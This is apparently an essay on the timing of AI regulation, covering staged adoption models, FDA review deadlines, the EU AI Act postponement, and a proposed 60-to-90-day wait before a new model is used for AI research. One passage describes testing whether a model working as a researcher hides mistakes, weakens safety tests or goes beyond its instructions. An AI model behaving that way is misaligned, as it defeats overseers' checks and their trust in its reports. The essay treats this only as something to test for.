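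Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks. He suggests that companies adopt rough safety practices now and keep revising them, and that governments encourage this instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting. This would produce practical experience sooner, but a company under pressure can also weaken a practice when revising it. A regulator that relies on revisions should at least require companies to publish and explain each one.

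### Letting a technology in gradually

A regulator can also let a technology into some parts of the economy before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model one that becomes more productive every year than the technology it replaces, but might also lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so society should begin with the sectors where the damage would be smallest. A sector should adopt the technology once:

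extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The loss includes all future damage and the output the old technology would have produced, minus the output of the new one.

In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive, and η is one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula also gives the earlier dates in this table.

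| Yearly growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half of sectors have adopted | All sectors have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The faster technology arrives sooner in the safest sectors but takes longer to reach the rest. Its damage grows with its abilities, so being unable to abandon it is worse. Its benefits also come later, so a few years' delay reduces their total value by less.

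These long waits depend heavily on how quickly people learn. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average instead of 20, the formula gives full adoption of the slower technology in under 12 years. A regulator can therefore allow wider use sooner if it finds harms faster, for example by requiring companies to report incidents.

The paradox about growth also disappears if the damage is smaller than the sector's output. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, although some caution is still worthwhile. The case for waiting is weaker when people can discover harms only by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out this possibility, but Gans studies it.

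Without regulation, companies adopt too early because they don't pay for all the damage they cause. In one of the paper's examples, a sector that would cause damage worth five times its output bears only about 2.2 times its output. By the same formula, all sectors would adopt the slower technology by about year 31 instead of year 43. A tax could correct this, but in the most harmful sector it would start at about 99% of output, which is close to a ban.

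A single tax rate for every sector can't always make sectors adopt a technology in the right order. For example, disinformation may be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy, so the sector that should adopt last may have the most reason to adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets less harmful sectors adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than doing nothing, but to find it the regulator needs to know roughly which uses would be most harmful.

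### What deadlines do to regulators

The best evidence on how deadlines affect a regulator comes from American drug reviews. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to finish its reviews within set times. In 2008 its target was to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required the agency to meet these targets.

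Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Approvals had begun to bunch up just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more problems later.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 |
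| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 |

If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn. But safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which would correspond to withdrawal rates between about 3% and 36%.

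The FDA disputed the findings. CTV News reported that the agency's own figures also showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but that the difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few withdrawals, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that deadlines do no harm. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drugs, said it would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse approval. That power helps only if officials use it when they are unsure, and refusing a useful drug also hurts patients.

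Carpenter's team later corrected its data, so its original odds ratios are best treated as rough. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2012), a larger study, again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. However, difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which would explain part of the pattern without rushing.

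The FDA may still have been right to set deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, so patients got new drugs more than a year earlier. Part of that improvement probably came from the extra reviewers the fees paid for. A regulator with a deadline needs enough staff to meet it and a way to extend it when a particular test is unfinished. It should also publish how many approvals it grants in the last weeks before the deadline and how those products perform later, so that outsiders can see whether it is rushing.

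### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union set deadlines for complying with its AI Act before it had finished telling companies how to comply. The Act, which took effect in August 2024, imposes extra duties on suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records and check that a system meets the requirements before selling it. Most of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but suppliers of AI built into products such as medical devices had another year.

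Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that turned the Act's general requirements into specific tests. Regulators presume that a system built to those standards complies with the law. But the European standards bodies fell behind. Without the standards, each supplier has to guess what a regulator will accept, and cautious suppliers may hold back a system that would have passed. Qi also points out that a standard nobody can define precisely may act as a delay instead of a quality test.

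In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products to August 2, 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

The postponement helped unprepared suppliers most. Those that had prepared on time lost part of their advantage over them, although they may still win customers who want a system that already meets the rules. Job applicants and borrowers lost up to 16 months of protection, and some may go without it for longer because the Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. This exemption also gives suppliers a reason to release systems just before the new deadline, which may lead to the rushed releases the Act was meant to prevent.

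Postponing a deadline also makes the next one less credible. Suppose preparing costs a company 10, and being unready when the deadline takes effect costs it 30. The company should prepare if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the deadline will hold. Once legislators have moved one deadline at the last minute, more companies will put that chance below a third. If many of them then do nothing, legislators will find it harder to enforce the next date.

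The European Commission had originally proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Tying the start to readiness avoids imposing duties that companies cannot yet meet. But companies help write the standards, so some might have had a reason to work slowly. The fixed latest dates limit how much they could gain by doing so. Legislators can reduce the problem by publishing, alongside the law, a simple test that applies until the full standard is ready.

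The postponement did not cover the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. It therefore offers evidence about dates for particular uses of AI, but little about when to release a leading model.

### Waiting periods, standards and liability

A regulator that wants developers to take more care before releasing a model has three main instruments.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | Main weakness |
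|---|---|---|
| Fixed waiting period | Let a set time pass before release | The time may pass without anyone testing the model |
| Minimum standard | Reach a set result before release | Officials may choose the wrong test or the wrong threshold |
| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | The developer may be unable to pay, or victims unable to prove the cause |

A minimum standard works best when officials can measure the danger. It removes the advantage of releasing an unfinished model, because nobody may sell one. But a standard that is too strict keeps useful models from the public. A standard in one country also leaves developers free to release earlier elsewhere.

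Liability doesn't require officials to predict which harms will occur. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes has as much reason to test as the public has to want testing. Qi studies a tax with a similar effect, which charges firms for the expected harm of each release. In the example of two racing firms, the tax delays the first release from time 0.38 to 0.78. That is still much earlier than the best date for society, 2.64, because each firm wants to be first.

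Liability does the least to deter the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of harm, so it has a reason to treat the danger as a tenth of its true size, which is too little to make testing worthwhile in the earlier example. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and says that complying with the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. thezvi agrees on both points. If compliance did protect companies, a developer that passed the official tests would have little reason to look for dangers the tests missed.

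A fixed waiting period is the easiest of the three to write into law, because anyone can check whether the required number of days has passed, but it is also the easiest to satisfy without making anything safer.

### Does waiting make models worse?

Qi claims that any mandatory waiting period makes released models worse. The claim depends on a rule that freezes a model once its developer announces that it is finished, as drug regulators do with a medicine under review. According to Qi, firms respond to the wait by announcing earlier so that they can still release on the original date, and so they freeze the model before it is as good as it would have been.

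Qi's own formula for a firm's payoff doesn't support this. Let a be the date on which the first firm announces, b the date on which the second does, and Δ the waiting period. The first firm announces at the earliest date when leading is worth as much as following:

0.7 × e^(−0.1(a + Δ)) × (1 − e^(−a)) = 0.3 × e^(−0.1(b + Δ)) × (1 − e^(−b))

The waiting period multiplies both sides by e^(−0.1Δ), so it cancels. The second firm still does best by announcing at 2.40, and the first still announces at 0.38. For a waiting period of 0.19, or about ten weeks if a unit of time is a year, the results are:

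| | No waiting period | Qi's claim | Result from Qi's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Quality of that model | 32% | 17% | 32% |
| First release | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

A firm that announces a month earlier gives up a month of improvement but gets ahead of its rival. Both effects are the same whether release follows immediately or ten weeks later, so the waiting period delays release without changing the model's quality. Qi calculates that the waiting period lowers total value to society from −0.587 to −1.144, but this calculation uses an incorrect announcement date. With the correct date, and keeping Qi's assumption that both firms release together, total value would rise slightly to −0.576, because a harmful release comes a little later.

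Qi adds that waiting periods do even more damage when quality is uncertain, because firms can't respond to news after they announce. But a firm that faces no waiting period also loses its chance to make pre-release changes once it releases the model. With or without a waiting period, a firm can keep developing for as long as it likes before announcing.

Firms would announce earlier if they could keep improving the model during the waiting period. They could then start the period at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, with the same quality as before. Qi says that such a waiting period would improve the model, but in this example only a period longer than 0.38 would do so. A regulator should therefore start the waiting period when testers receive the version the developer intends to release, and restart at least part of it if that version changes substantially. Testers should still allow repairs,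 because a rule against them would leave known faults in the product.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before launch. Qi treats this as an example of a mandatory delay, but the requirement also works as a minimum standard because a provider can fail the assessment. There is no good evidence yet on whether the requirement has made Chinese models better or worse.

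A waiting period helps only if someone uses the time to test the model and can act on the results. In the testing example, waiting was worth 65 if a failed test stopped the release, but only 25 if the developer released the model anyway. If a regulator can't refuse a release, the developer decides whether a failed test stops it.

A developer can lose less from a legal waiting period than from a voluntary one, because its rivals have to wait too. Suppose that 10 of the 15 the developer loses by delaying is business that would go to a rival. If the rule binds both, the developer loses only 5, and testing first is worth 75. If the rule binds only one of them, the other is more likely to release first, and the one that has to wait still loses customers.

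### The proposal to wait 60 to 90 days

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The time would let researchers test the new model and improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

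The proposal addresses the danger that research will speed up so much that people can no longer follow it. A ban on research use would do little to stop criminals from misusing a model on sale. Developers could still sell a model during this period if it met the other rules, so the race to release first would be mostly unaffected.

As with Anthropic's 14-day rule, a developer loses more progress the more the new model would have helped:

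| Effect of the new model on research speed | Progress lost in 60 days | Progress lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule also limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six rounds a year and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's 14-day rule would allow 26. This is the best argument for the proposal, because the limit holds however fast the models become. But the rule doesn't limit how much better each new model can be, so even four very large improvements in a year could be dangerous.

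Two or three months is long enough for useful tests. A first round of tests, repairs and a retest took 20 working days in the earlier schedule, so testers could complete two such rounds in 60 days and three in 90. They should concentrate on how the model would behave as a researcher, for example by giving it research tasks with opportunities to hide mistakes, weaken a safety test or go beyond its instructions, and checking whether it does. Testers can't find out in 90 days whether staff will stop checking the model's work after relying on it for a year.

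The law would also have to say what happens on the last day if the tests are incomplete. If the developer may go ahead automatically, officials will face the same pressure as the FDA's reviewers. If the developer has to wait for a decision, a slow agency could block research indefinitely. Under Amodei's plan, a qualified agency could extend the period, according to Freedom Bunker. It would be reasonable to let the agency extend it for a fixed time if it names the unfinished test and publishes its reasons. After that, the agency should have to either approve the model for research or reject it.

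Amodei's plan would let regulators stop the training or deployment of a model that doesn't meet safety requirements, Business Today reports. Without that power, a developer could let the 60 to 90 days pass, ignore the test results and use the model as planned.

The phrase "much more capable" also needs a definition. If the wait applied to any model that scored at least five points higher than the developer's previous one on Epoch AI's index, a developer whose models each improved by two points would never have to wait. The law should compare each model with the last one that completed the waiting period. It should also cover other companies' research with the model, because otherwise two developers could use each other's new models while their own were waiting.

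### Objections to a legal waiting period

Some critics think the proposal is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They are right that a waiting period alone stops nothing. If no test can show that a system is controllable, another 90 days of testing won't help, and refusing permission is the only safe answer. But a ban has to define the systems it covers before anyone has built them, which is the hardest form of Collingridge's problem. A regulator with the power to refuse could get much of the same protection by requiring developers to show that they can control a system before they continue.

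Some critics worry more about the regulator than about the technology. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials in check. He also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would keep out new competitors. A rule limited to the most capable models wouldn't affect most start-ups, though it could make it harder for a start-up to catch up with the leading companies.

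The worry about officials has some basis, because the US government didn't publish its evidence for the suspension of Claude Fable 5. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed limiting the power to block models to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A law could provide this protection by requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court, with secret evidence shown only to the judge.

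President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Suppose an American developer finishes two models a year, each of which would double its research speed, and must wait 90 days before using each one. It would lose about 90 days of progress a year. If a Chinese rival otherwise kept pace and faced no such rule, a seven-month lead would last a little over two years. If each model made research only 20% faster, the same lead would last about seven years. The rule would use up the American lead fastest when new models sped up research the most.

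Amodei would slow China down by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping Chinese companies from using data centers remotely, and strengthening protection against theft. Nobody knows how much time these measures would gain, so a regulator could review the waiting period every year against the best estimate of the lead over China and the results of the tests. If the tests kept finding serious faults, a shrinking lead would be a reason to seek an agreement with China, since dropping the tests would leave the faults in place.

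It is also unclear whether Congress will pass such a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes better prospects, because Democrats won the midterm elections decisively and public concern about AI has grown. In late November, legislators were negotiating over adding export controls to a defense bill that had to pass by year-end. Amodei supports those controls, but they would not create a waiting period.
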